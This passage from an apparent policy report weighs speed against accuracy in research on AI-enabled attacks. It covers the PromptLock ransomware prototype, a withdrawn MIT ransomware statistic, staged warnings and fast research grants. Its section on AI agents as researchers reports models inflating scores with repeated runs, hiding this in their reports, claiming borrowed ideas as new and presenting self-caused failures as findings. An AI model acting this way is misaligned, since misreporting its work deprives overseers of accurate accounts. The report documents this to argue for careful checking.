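ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) describes PromptLock, ransomware that contained written instructions for a language model instead of the usual ready-made code for locking a victim's files. PromptLock sent these instructions to a small open-weight model from OpenAI and ran the short scripts the model wrote to list the files on a computer, inspect them, copy some out and encrypt them. Because the model writes new code each time, two attacks may look quite different, which makes them harder for antivirus programs to recognise.

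Doctoral student Md Raz and colleagues at New York University (NYU) had built the program to find out whether such an attack was feasible, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned that the program was theirs two days after its announcement. NYU's *Cybersecurity News and Insights* dates the university's own announcement of the research to 28 August. ESET added a correction to its article on 3 September.

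ESET was more careful than the news coverage. It said from the start that nobody had seen PromptLock used in an attack and that the malware was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. But the headline announced the first AI-powered ransomware, and CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* summarised ESET's claim as a discovery "in the wild", which normally means criminals are using something. Many readers presumably remembered the headline and missed the caveat.

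ESET still maintained that PromptLock was the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible if a laboratory prototype counts as a case. SecurityWeek took a stricter view of the prototype but reported that AI-powered ransomware had arrived anyway. In the same month as ESET's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data and extort money from at least 17 organisations. The alarm was therefore wrong about who had made PromptLock but broadly right about where attacks were heading.

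It is unclear whether waiting would have prevented the mistake. ESET knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded the file. It could have asked other companies and universities whether they recognised it, which might have taken a few days. The NYU team could also have put its name in the file or warned antivirus companies beforehand. However, CyberScoop reports that ESET's discovery and the news about it led the team to announce its project earlier than planned, so ESET might have learned nothing if it had waited two days to publish.

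A cautious reader may be most troubled by how much the mistake helped the researchers. Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" and said that presenting the program as being in the wild had led to widespread coverage. A university press release about a prototype would probably have attracted far less interest. If exaggerating a threat earns more attention than describing it accurately, researchers and companies have a reason to be less careful next time.

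### The claim about 80% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper dated 10 April, made a more serious error. It claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management wrote the paper with two employees of Safe Security, a company that sells cyber risk products.

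The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. The team labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups. The attacks listed for the eight groups add up to 2,272. If a group had used a chatbot once to polish a ransom note, the team would have counted hundreds of its attacks as driven by AI.

The evidence for the labels was also poor. For four groups, including the two largest, the paper cited advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. None of those advisories mentioned AI, according to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025). These four groups accounted for 1,707 attacks, three quarters of those the paper labelled AI-driven. For a fifth group, Akira, the cited web page warned that the group was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. Siegel and colleagues used this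 prediction as evidence about attacks in the two previous years. The smallest of the eight groups, FunkSec, did have a source that described it as AI-powered, but it carried out only 74 attacks, or 2.6% of all those recorded.

Other mistakes should have made readers cautious. The paper gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both were conventional self-spreading programs from 2017. Its text also attributed 155 attacks to one group and 189 to another, but a table on the same page swapped the two numbers.

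The claim lasted more than six months. On 11 September Sivesind (2025) repeated the 80.83% figure to security industry readers in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assuring them it was "based on comprehensive, real-world data". In late October the security researcher Kevin Beaumont publicly called the paper absurd. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. By 31 October MIT had taken the paper offline. It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

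There is little sign that haste caused this error, although people who distrust fast research often find the case useful. The team was analysing attacks from the two previous years and had no emergency to respond to. It needed somebody to search the four CISA advisories for the words "artificial intelligence", which would have taken an afternoon. A slower timetable without that check would have produced the same number. Safe Security's interest in AI-related cyber risk also deserves some suspicion, and extra months would not have removed that interest.

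### The case for publishing less

Even accurate reports can be too numerous to be useful. Dan Baer, interim president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggested in *Mission over Model* (August 2026) that the think tank might be right to publish less because of AI. He noticed that funders were starting to expect a report that once took six months of a researcher's time to take much less, now that AI can find sources and outline ideas.

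Baer thinks this expectation is mistaken, because think tanks developed when specialised information was scarce. Officials once welcomed a clear overview of, say, nuclear proliferation. Now they can get a respectable one from a chatbot in a minute, and they have more text than they can read. Baer therefore expects Carnegie to produce fewer summaries and commentaries and to concentrate on new findings, fieldwork and arguments against prevailing views, all of which take longer. He also expects experts to spend more time guiding officials through existing material.

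He calls these ideas "emergent intuitions" and admits that he holds them weakly. He objects to the volume of text rather than to errors in it, so his argument supports caution only indirectly. It also applies less well to a threat that appeared last week, because a chatbot, like a rapid evidence service, has little to summarise that early. Short, plain explanations of a new threat are still scarce for the first few weeks, which is when an official might use one.

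Another of Baer's suggestions could affect response time more. He wonders whether Carnegie should keep some of its research private and deliver it to decision-makers in person, so that AI systems do not strip out the context. A private briefing may reach officials sooner than a finished report would, but everyone else might never see the research, including researchers who could have found a mistake.

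The surge in easily produced text has already led to a new check on publication. On 31 October 2025 arXiv, the server where most computer scientists post their preprints, announced a stricter practice for computer science review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. These papers must be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before they are submitted to arXiv, and the submission must include proof of acceptance. Acceptance at a workshop, where review is usually lighter, is generally not enough.

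The server's staff said that language models had made such papers quick to write and that they were receiving hundreds of review articles each month, most of them little more than annotated reading lists. Volunteer moderators could not judge the quality of so many. Moderators had always had discretion over these types of paper, so the announcement was more a stricter application of existing practice than a new rule.

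Papers that report new experiments are exempt, so a team that tests a model's hacking skills can still post its results at once. The delay affects people who combine others' findings or propose a policy, such as a legal safe harbour for researchers. Large computer science conferences usually take two to four months to decide on a paper, and most have one deadline a year. Authors who don't want to wait can post the paper on their own website, as think tanks already do, but fewer researchers will find it there. This check may be reasonable for a server that has to protect its moderators, but it is poorly suited to new threats because it delays a sound four-page synthesis written in a week as much as a bad one.

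### AI agents as researchers

AI agents could shorten the time it takes to run a study, because they can work through the night, write test software and run hundreds of experiments. But tests published in 2026 suggest that using them would also lengthen the time it takes to check the work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power for each question, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains what this kind of test adds to ordinary benchmarks, which mostly consist of narrow tasks whose answers a program can check.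 Studies of new threats seldom have answers that anyone can look up.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, tried a different method in October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would match one from a recent human paper neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement in the human paper, after adjusting for the extra training time the method needed. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

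Both models nevertheless reported progress. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look good because scores vary by chance. The best of ten identical runs will score, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. According to the transcripts, both models had recognised that the repeats would falsely raise their scores. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final report. Sol's report did not mention them. Both models also presented borrowed ideas as new in their reports. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check every result carefully.

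The training data of two newer models probably included the human paper. These models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so a lack of original ideas was only part of the difficulty.

Later that month, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported how AI models performed on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, such as planning experiments and designing charts. Epoch graded the models against the standard it applies to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

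In that test, GPT-6 Astra set up a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This mistake would be serious in threat research, where too small a token budget hides what a model can do.

Agents are getting better quickly. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one attempt, and Epoch had begun to automate part of that work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and again none met the employee standard. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, well above the best result in October, although the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. Models also tended to accept their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better human work, which casts doubt on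 how well they could review one another's studies. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) judged that abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

How much time an agent saves depends on how much checking its work needs. Suppose a team normally spends 20 days on a study and five on checking it. If an agent does the study in two days but the team needs 15 to check it, the total falls from 25 days to 17. Saving about a third of the time is useful, but it is far less than the tenfold speedup on the study itself. The saving is likely to be largest where people have already written and tested the protocol and the agent only has to run it on a new model, since agents do best on clearly defined tasks. Asking an agent to decide what a strange result means is much riskier.

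### Warning people in stages

Researchers can avoid part of the choice between speed and accuracy through staged release, which means sharing different information with different people at different times. The term became familiar in AI in 2019, when OpenAI published increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, but it can apply to evidence as well as models.

A simple calculation shows why stages make sense. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is correct, *H* the harm it would prevent if correct, and *F* the harm it would do if false. Issuing the warning is better than staying silent when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, or in other words when

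*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

A private message to a dozen network defenders does little harm if it turns out to be false. If *F* is 1 and *H* is 20, the message is worth sending once the threat is about 5% likely to be real. A public announcement can cause panic, waste work at thousands of companies and damage the researchers' reputation. If this raises *F* to 10 while *H* stays at 20, the researchers should wait until they are at least 33% sure. If a quick check could settle the matter, they should usually wait longer, because the formula only compares warning with staying silent and leaves out the option of checking first.

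Nobody can measure *F* and *H* this neatly, and *F* grows if a team has already been wrong twice, but the calculation still gives a sensible order for releasing findings. The team first tells the people who can confirm or stop the threat, and states clearly how uncertain the evidence is. A short public note can follow after basic checks, then the full study with its data. The most dangerous details may never need to be public. The NYU team similarly published a paper on its ransomware but withheld scripts and other material that attackers could have used. This probably gave defenders only limited protection, because the team had needed nothing more than free software, rented hardware and a few graphics processors.

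Early notes also need a standard way to express confidence. British intelligence analysts, for example, use a fixed scale on which "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 75%. Separating observations from inferences also helps. In the PromptLock case, ESET could be almost certain that the program existed and used a language model, fairly confident that it was unfinished, and quite unsure who had written it. A headline reporting only that the program existed and used a language model would have been less exciting, but it would not have needed correction.

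Labels for the type of evidence can be equally simple. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, classified PromptLock as a hazard because it could plausibly lead to harm but had not caused any. The monitor has a separate category for incidents that have caused harm, so an official who sees the word "hazard" knows at once that nobody has attacked a hospital with this program.

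Staged release also has drawbacks. A privileged group hears first, and a company in that group may gain an advantage over its competitors. Private warnings leak, and they give outside experts no chance to object, so an agency can come to believe a mistaken warning before anyone competent has seen the evidence. Readers also drop caveats, however carefully the researchers word them, as the coverage of PromptLock showed.

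### Correcting mistakes after publication

Some researchers prefer to publish early and let others find the errors. The PromptLock announcement is a fairly good example of how this can work. The people who knew the truth saw it and contacted ESET, which updated its article eight days after publication.

Correction can be slow when no qualified reader has a reason to examine a paper. The MIT paper had been in circulation for months before Beaumont and Hutchins, both well-known critics, read it, and it then disappeared within days. Neither had been appointed to review it. A funder of fast studies could avoid depending on such luck by paying two outside experts to examine each study within a week of publication, and by requiring its authors to post the criticism beside the original.

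Corrections also often miss people who saw the original claim. A person who read in September that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks would have to come across the story again to learn that MIT had withdrawn the paper. MIT took the paper offline, but Gooding's article now links to an archived copy. That helps anyone who wants to examine the mistake, but a notice on MIT's own page, with the wrong number crossed out and the reason beside it, would reach more of the people who go back to check.

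### The cost of silence

False alarms are easier to count than warnings that came too late. A withdrawn paper leaves a public record, but if a team spends four extra months polishing a correct result, the companies attacked in the meantime will probably never know that the result existed. A researcher or funder who wants to avoid embarrassment therefore has a reason to wait even when waiting does more harm.

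Medicine has long accepted early announcements when the result is important enough. The RECOVERY investigators announced their dexamethasone result a month before a journal published it, which was fairly safe because the trial's monitoring committee had been checking the data throughout. A team that tests AI models without similar checks would take a much bigger risk by announcing a result on the day it gets it.

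Officials will hear about a threat even if careful researchers say nothing. Security companies will publish their own reports, and journalists will ask whoever is available. The 80% figure spread partly because many people were asking how much ransomware involves AI, and it was a precise answer. Even with half of its study unfinished, a public-interest team would have given reporters something better to quote if it had answered, "We can confirm only a small share so far, and here is how we counted."

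## Whether fast grants produce sound research

Funders have made quick grants for decades but have seldom checked whether the research was sound. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American university research outside medicine, has the longest record. From 1990 to 2006, its Small Grants for Exploratory Research let programme officers, the staff in charge of each field, award money without outside review. Grants were at first limited to $200,000 and two years.

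A researcher usually discussed the idea with the officer, then sent a proposal of a few pages. These conversations discouraged hopeless applications, which helps explain why NSF accepted 76% of these proposals in fiscal 2005, more than three times its rate for reviewed proposals. It made 4,972 awards in all, averaging about $54,000.

### What "transformative" meant

*Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) reported that more than 10% of these grants had led to transformative results. The evaluators, commissioned by NSF, interviewed 20 programme managers and surveyed more than 4,000 grant holders, 80% of whom replied. They looked for projects that the grant holder or programme officer considered transformative, then checked examples against citations and other documents. One grant supported early work on passing DNA through tiny pores, which became the basis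 of a new way to read genetic sequences.

Wagner and Alexander describe the successes as "creating whole new fields of scientific inquiry". Ten per cent of the 4,972 grants is about 500, and it is hard to believe that 500 small grants each created a field in 16 years. The figure more likely includes many projects that contributed to a new field or opened a promising line of work.

The 10% figure also has no proper baseline. The evaluators compared it with a 2007 suggestion by the US National Academies that about 3% of research projects might be expected to have transformative results. The 3% was an expectation rather than a measured rate. Nobody had applied the same survey and citation checks to ordinary NSF grants, which might also have scored 10%.

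The evaluation has a bigger gap for research on new threats. NSF also used the scheme for urgent work after disasters, but Wagner and Alexander left these grants out because their purpose was different. Campaigners quote the evaluation in favour of fast grants, even though it excludes the urgent ones. Urgent grants may have been fairly numerous at times. Wagner and Alexander put them below 5% of the total in any one year, but the scheme made only about 310 grants in an average year, and they counted 220 with "Katrina" in the title after the hurricane of August 2005.

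Many grant holders later submitted a regular proposal based on their findings. Of those proposals, 73% won funding, 18% failed and the rest were awaiting a decision. NSF's ordinary success rate was about 25% at most. The grant holders may have been better than average, but a small grant seems at least to have given many of them something that reviewers found convincing.

### RAPID and EAGER

By 2009 NSF had replaced the scheme with Rapid Response Research (RAPID) for urgent work and Early-concept Grants for Exploratory Research (EAGER) for untested ideas.

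| | RAPID | EAGER |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Data, facilities or equipment that may soon be unavailable | Early work on untested ideas that might change a field |
| Highest award | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Longest duration | One year | Two years |
| Project description | Up to five pages | Up to eight pages |
| Review | NSF staff, with outside reviewers only if the officer wants them | The same |

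These ceilings come from NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), which raised both by $100,000 on 8 December 2025. NSF's *Chapter II*, its instructions for applicants, still gives the old amounts. Applicants first send a short outline and can submit a full proposal only after a programme officer agrees by email, so a researcher with an unsuitable idea finds out before writing it up.

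Research on AI-enabled attacks only partly fits RAPID. Monmouth University lists cyber incidents among the events the grants cover, and server logs from a recent attack may soon disappear. But NSF excludes projects that collect only lasting data. A test of a commercial AI model might therefore be ineligible if the model will still be on sale next year, even though the results will be of little use to officials by then. EAGER could pay for the test if the method is new. NSF could help more by also treating evidence as perishable when it will soon lose its value.

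The highest RAPID award, $300,000, would also be too small for a large test. Ten attempts at each of 100 exercises would require 1,000 attempts, but at the price of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and with AISI's larger token budget, $300,000 buys between 150 and 750. The award also has to cover the university's overheads.

### NSF and NIH in 2020

NSF's procedure worked quickly during the pandemic. According to IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), NSF called for pandemic proposals in April 2020 and its awards peaked in May. NIH had accepted proposals since February, but its awards peaked in September, as they do in a normal year. NSF's *RAPID responders* reports that the agency had made more than 400 RAPID awards by 20 May.

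Over the whole year, NSF made more than 800 pandemic grants worth $140 million, an average of about $175,000 each. Nearly all of them were RAPID or EAGER grants, which usually reach researchers in less than a month, whereas an ordinary federal grant takes 9 to 12 months to review. NIH remained a much more important funder than NSF, spending about ten times as much on the pandemic.

The difference was partly legal, because Congress lets NSF skip outside review for certain grants but requires NIH to use it for most of its own. But RADx-Tech, an NIH programme for companies developing COVID-19 tests, used outside reviewers and still took an average of only 35 days to fund successful applicants. Industry specialists worked 40-hour weeks for little or no pay, and they had few applicants and one narrow goal. Such volunteers would be hard to find every time a developer released a new AI model.

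The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants NIH to have the same freedom as NSF. It points out that NSF's RAPID grants supported the Johns Hopkins dashboard of COVID-19 cases and the first COVID-19 test approved by the US drug regulator. IFP chose these examples because they succeeded, and it concedes that they don't settle whether NSF gave up quality for speed. Nobody compared a fair sample of NSF's pandemic studies with NIH's.

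The think tank also argues that in a crisis a funder should care more about its biggest successes than about its average project. This makes more sense for treatments than for warnings. A drug that fails in the laboratory does little harm, and one that works may save millions of people. But a badly designed threat study can cause a false alarm, so its funder has to consider the worst results as well as the best.

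But outside review might not prevent those bad results. A memo from FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, cites a 2007 Cochrane review that found no studies directly testing whether grant review improves the quality of research. A 2018 review by the research organisation RAND found much the same gap. Some newer studies found that projects with better NIH review scores had modestly more impact. Review may do some good, but nobody has measured how much a funder loses by leaving it out.

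### Why programme officers rarely use fast grants

NSF has never used its fast grants as much as its rules allow. Officers could spend up to 5% of their budgets on the original scheme, but a 2001 review found that the scheme made up about 0.6% of the agency's operating budget. When RAPID and EAGER began, NSF's director again encouraged officers to spend up to 5%. *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*, an essay by David Lang, who runs a small-grants programme at the Experiment Foundation, shows that the two schemes together stayed below 3% even in 2020.

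*Micro-ARPAs* (Lang 2024), an earlier policy memo, put the recent share of these grants at just over 1%. Lang found no formal study of why it was so low. From what programme officers told him, the most likely explanation is that large grants carry higher stakes and attract more attention, so small ones have to wait. Wagner and Alexander suspected that NSF did not reward staff for taking risks. An officer who awards a RAPID grant also has no outside panel to share the blame if the project fails.

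Lang proposes that NSF appoint people whose only job, perhaps part-time, is to award small grants, using $50–100 million a year from existing RAPID and EAGER spending. This seems sensible, because a fast procedure helps little if the person in charge is busy with other work. Lang's foundation makes similar grants, mostly under $10,000, so he has experience of the work but also a reason to favour it.

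RAPID grants may soon take longer to award. Cobb (2026) reports in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* that NSF has drafted rules under which senior leaders would review funding recommendations and a grants officer would check each award for risk. NSF took comments on the draft until 24 August. If it applies these steps to RAPID, a grant that now depends mainly on one programme officer may have to wait for several people.

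### Fast Grants

Private donors went further in 2020. Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen launched Fast Grants in April, about ten days after they had the idea. They wanted applications to take less than 30 minutes and decisions to be made within 48 hours. According to the founders' account in Future, an online publication of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the first round met the 48-hour target and later rounds took up to two weeks.

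The founders of Fast Grants raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants from more than 6,000 applications. Awards ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, according to Stiffman (2023), in *Quick grants from tech billionaires aim to speed up science research*. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, read the applications. At least three reviewers assessed each successful application. They did not have to agree, because the founders preferred a project that one or two reviewers loved to one that no reviewer objected to.

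The founders estimate that each reviewer worked 20 to 40 hours. That is 400 to 800 hours in total, or four to eight minutes per application. In eight minutes, an expert can probably recognise a good laboratory with a sensible plan, but is unlikely to find a subtle mistake in an experiment's design.

Much of the selection came from the eligibility rules, which limited applications to scientists who ran their own laboratory or research programme and were already working on COVID-19. Recipients already had staff, equipment and a project, so the money could be useful within days. A similar fund for AI security would be fast only if enough teams already had these in place.

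Even so, funding alone did not always get research started. Fast Grants paid for several American trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and other internal bodies were slow to approve them. A quick grant would similarly do little to help a team still waiting for access to an AI model.

### Why a survey of winners proves little

When the founders later surveyed the recipients, 32% of those who answered said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. Taken at face value, these are excellent results for a programme that its founders put together in ten days.

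The recipients, however, could only guess what they would have done without the money. They also had reasons to be generous in their answers, since they were grateful and might want another grant. The founders did not say how many recipients replied, and satisfied ones may have been more willing to reply. The founders think it quite possible that most of the projects would have found money eventually. Their best judgement is that the programme sped up some important work by perhaps six months, and they accept that it did not change the timing of the vaccines.

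Surveying rejected applicants would have been a much better test. From the more than 5,700 rejected applications, the founders could have picked a few hundred that narrowly missed a grant and asked the applicants what became of their projects. If half of those projects had gone ahead on other money by the end of 2020, then about half of the funded projects would probably have gone ahead without the grant, whatever their leaders believed.

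The survey also measured speed rather than accuracy. The founders found 356 papers that credited Fast Grants, some of them highly cited, but a highly cited paper can be wrong. Finding out whether quick selection leads to worse research requires comparing the research itself. The consultancy Technopolis did this for a scheme of Britain's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) that used anonymous two-page applications. *Evaluation of the ESRC Transformative Research Scheme* describes how senior academics compared the scheme's outputs with those of standard grants without knowing which were which. A funder of AI security research could copy this method at little cost.

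### Scientists' objections

In *Not so fast with fast funding*, philosophers of science Holmes and Rubin (2022) accept that Fast Grants succeeded as a response to the pandemic. But they object to making such grants a new standard, because they expect this would seriously harm transparency and equity, and they doubt it would bring the promised gains in creativity and efficiency.

The founders' results support the worry about equity. They had expected to find good projects outside the most prestigious universities, but a large share of the grants went to people at the top twenty. Reviewers did not formally score an applicant's institution, but a reviewer with a few minutes per application may fall back on familiar names. Alternatively, the top universities may have sent the best proposals, and many of their scientists had received little or no other money for the work.

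Some infectious-disease specialists doubted that such hasty review could produce well-designed studies, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites an October 2020 *Washington Post* article. Others told Stiffman they were uneasy about a few technology billionaires deciding what scientists should study. David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University, thought such funding could be useful within limits but doubted it would change science more broadly. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, welcomed the experiments but complained that reformers of science generally act on good intentions "without good evidence" of whether their changes work.

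For research on AI-enabled attacks, lack of transparency is probably the most serious concern. If a small group of donors and reviewers picks projects within two days, outsiders can't easily tell whether they favoured friends or avoided studies that might embarrass a donor's company. A fund could reduce suspicion without delaying payment by publishing each award, the reviewers' names and a paragraph of reasons soon after the decision.

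### Calls without deadlines

A funder can also save time by accepting proposals throughout the year. Applicants then avoid an average wait of six months for the next annual call, so if processing still takes five months, the average time to payment falls from eleven months to five.

This is arithmetic, and there is little evidence on how such calls work in practice. *No-deadlines Synthetic Control and Exploratory Outcomes Analysis* (Fesler and Fox, 2022), a memo for NSF, examines two programmes, for Arctic and Antarctic research, that had dropped their deadlines. It compares each programme with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of similar programmes that still had deadlines. A simple comparison of the years before and after could have misled them, because other events also affect applications, such as the five-week government shutdown in fiscal 2019. Fesler and Fox chose the weights so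 that the mix closely followed each polar programme before the change, then used it to estimate what would have happened if the deadlines had stayed.

The two programmes received between 123 and 128 fewer proposals than the estimate. Reviewers were also 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to rate proposals as only fair. This may be because researchers no longer rushed to submit half-finished ideas before the deadline. Fewer and better proposals would also leave reviewers more time for each.

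Fesler and Fox call the findings exploratory and warn against applying them to other programmes. They compared each case with only six or seven programmes and did not test for statistical significance. The memo gives some reason to think that dropping deadlines won't swamp a funder with applications. But it leaves out how long NSF took to decide, so it doesn't show whether decisions get faster. Without a deadline, staff may let proposals pile up until there are enough for a panel meeting.

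### Lotteries

A lottery like the Volkswagen Foundation's draws only from proposals that have passed a quality threshold and that reviewers can't reliably tell apart, so a panel doesn't have to rank them.

A lottery alone removes only some of the delay in awarding grants. Staff still have to screen proposals, find reviewers and pay the winners, so a foundation whose board and payment office cause most of the delay would save little time. In security research, staff also have to screen out projects that could help attackers. For an urgent threat, the draw might exclude the only team that already has access to the relevant model.

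Lotteries also let a funder see what its money changed, which the Fast Grants survey could not show. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so the funder can follow both for two years and compare their results. Both groups would have to be larger than in a typical AI security programme. With 20 winners and 20 losers, the funder could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as 70% of winners completing a useful study against 30% of losers.

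The Paris Peace Forum found no published evidence that any funder had tried awarding grants by lottery for research on AI-enabled attacks. It also found no published evidence that funders had tried other remedies it lists, such as reserving a fixed share of the budget for risky projects or treating strong disagreement among reviewers as a sign that a proposal may be unusually original.

### Whether short grants make researchers careless

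A researcher with one year of funding might cut corners that someone with five years would not. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) tested this by surveying professors at the 150 American universities with the most research funding. The survey presented each professor with an imaginary grant of random size and length and asked how it would change their work. The options included taking more risks, working faster and making results more accurate or reliable.

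Professors offered longer or larger grants were less inclined to speed up their work. Longer grants also made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Neither the size nor the length of the grant affected how much they would focus on accuracy.

All the effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30%, about as much as a funder might realistically do, changed the probability that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. A funder therefore shouldn't expect a somewhat shorter grant to make people work much faster, and has little reason to fear that it will make them careless. However, professors may not want to admit, even to themselves, that they would be less careful with less time.

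In a second exercise, the average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year. Researchers seem to care much more about the amount than the duration, so a short grant of a decent size should attract good applicants. But the grants were hypothetical, and an AI evaluator at a small non-profit may value a second year of salary more than a tenured professor does.

### Rapid funds for AI security researchers

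Several funders offered AI security researchers fairly quick funding in 2025 and 2026. The table gives the time from a randomly chosen day to a decision, excluding the time spent writing a proposal.

| Fund | Procedure | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants | Short application, perhaps a call for more than $5,000 | About a week |
| NSF's RAPID | Outline, five-page proposal, staff review | Usually less than a month, including payment |
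| A fund AISI opened in March 2025 | Expression of interest, full application prepared with an AISI researcher, decision | Up to about ten weeks |
| Foresight Institute's AI security grants | Quarterly deadline, staff review, technical advisers | About 14 weeks on average, 21 at most |

The time for RAPID comes from IFP's description of past practice, and the others are based on the funders' own targets. UK AI Security Institute staff allowed two to four weeks to shortlist applicants, about two weeks for the full application and up to four weeks for the decision. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* says the institute will try to decide within eight weeks of each deadline. The table adds six and a half weeks to this for the average wait until a deadline.

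Funders rarely publish their actual decision times. Manifund, a platform that passes donations to AI safety projects, reports from experience on both sides of grantmaking that some funders in the field take months to decide and others take days. It recommends BlueDot Impact and the AISTOF fund for their speed.

A grant programme's name is a poor guide to its speed. Under its previous name, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a programme called *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, but the selection process was thorough and fairly conventional. According to the institute's later account, more than 150 outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute then chose 20. This process may well have picked good projects, but it included most of the steps that make an ordinary grant slow.

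The fastest grants are very small. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, made 77 grants worth just over $50,000, or about $650 each. Most paid for computing power and access to models. It has since raised the limit to $10,000 and gives priority to people in its own community. At AISI's larger token budget, $10,000 would pay for 5 to 25 attempts at an exercise with Mythos 5.2. This is enough to check someone else's surprising result, but not to measure what a new model can do.

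Manifund has also helped to run larger programmes. In 2026 it announced a $1 million round with three initial reviewers, and the AI researcher Leo Gao used it to make ten grants of $10,000. Gao began the programme on the day he sent Manifund a draft of the plan. Foresight Institute awards between $4.5 million and $5.5 million a year, so it can support more substantial studies, but applicants wait about three months on average.

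A team that needs $200,000 within a month has very few funders it can turn to. RAPID, which is mostly for American universities, is the clearest option, but it may soon get slower. None of the private funds appears to have compared its projects with those of a slower funder, so there is little evidence on whether their quick choices were good. BlueDot Impact judged that its programme had worked, then expanded it.

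### Long-term funding with quick supplements

The Paris Peace Forum writes that this field needs both long-term capacity and answers within months. Funders could try to provide both by giving a team core funding for several years and letting it ask for a supplement when a new threat appears. The funder would check the team's finances, legal status and safety rules at the start, so a later request would need only a page or two and a decision by one or two people.

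Experience from the pandemic supports the idea that fast grants depend on earlier long-term funding. NSF credits the success of its RAPID awards to decades of spending on basic research, people and equipment. The founders of Fast Grants make a similar point about vaccines. Before 2020, three NIH grants to the University of Texas at Austin led to a stabilised form of the virus's spike protein, which both Moderna and BioNTech used. Fast grants alone build little of this research capacity. Grant holders in NSF's original scheme told Wagner and Alexander that their projects were too short to train students.

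A $300,000 supplement would add about 9% to the yearly cost of a team of ten at the CNAS rate. A director could also keep that amount in reserve and spend it without asking anyone, which would be even faster. But if every team kept a reserve, a lot of money would go unspent.

Suppose ten teams each have a one-in-five chance of needing $300,000 in a given year. Separate reserves would tie up $3 million. If the teams' needs were independent, a shared pool of $1.2 million, enough for four supplements, would meet every request in about 97% of years. But their needs would not be independent, because a model like Mythos Preview could lead all ten teams to apply in the same week. The pool would be empty after the fourth supplement, and the funder would have to choose among the teams or, better, ask them to divide the work.

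Core funding also favours organisations that funders already know. Fast Grants had an open call and still mostly helped established laboratories. A closed list of approved teams would presumably be harder for newcomers to enter. A funder could keep perhaps a third of the pool for outsiders and accept that vetting them will take a few weeks longer. It would also have to make someone responsible for the supplements, or they might be used as little as NSF's small grants were.

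No funder seems to have tested this combination on AI-enabled attacks, and the evidence for its parts comes almost entirely from medicine and basic science. A cheaper version would be easy to try. A funder could add a sentence to its existing contracts that lets researchers move up to a fifth of their grant to an urgent threat and explain afterwards. A team with a $1 million grant could then start the same day with up to $200,000, if it had not already spent the money. When the pandemic began, many American scientists already had grants but were waiting for permission to spend them on COVID-19, and FAS says the wait reportedly lasted several months.

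## How researchers measured internet worms and software flaws within days

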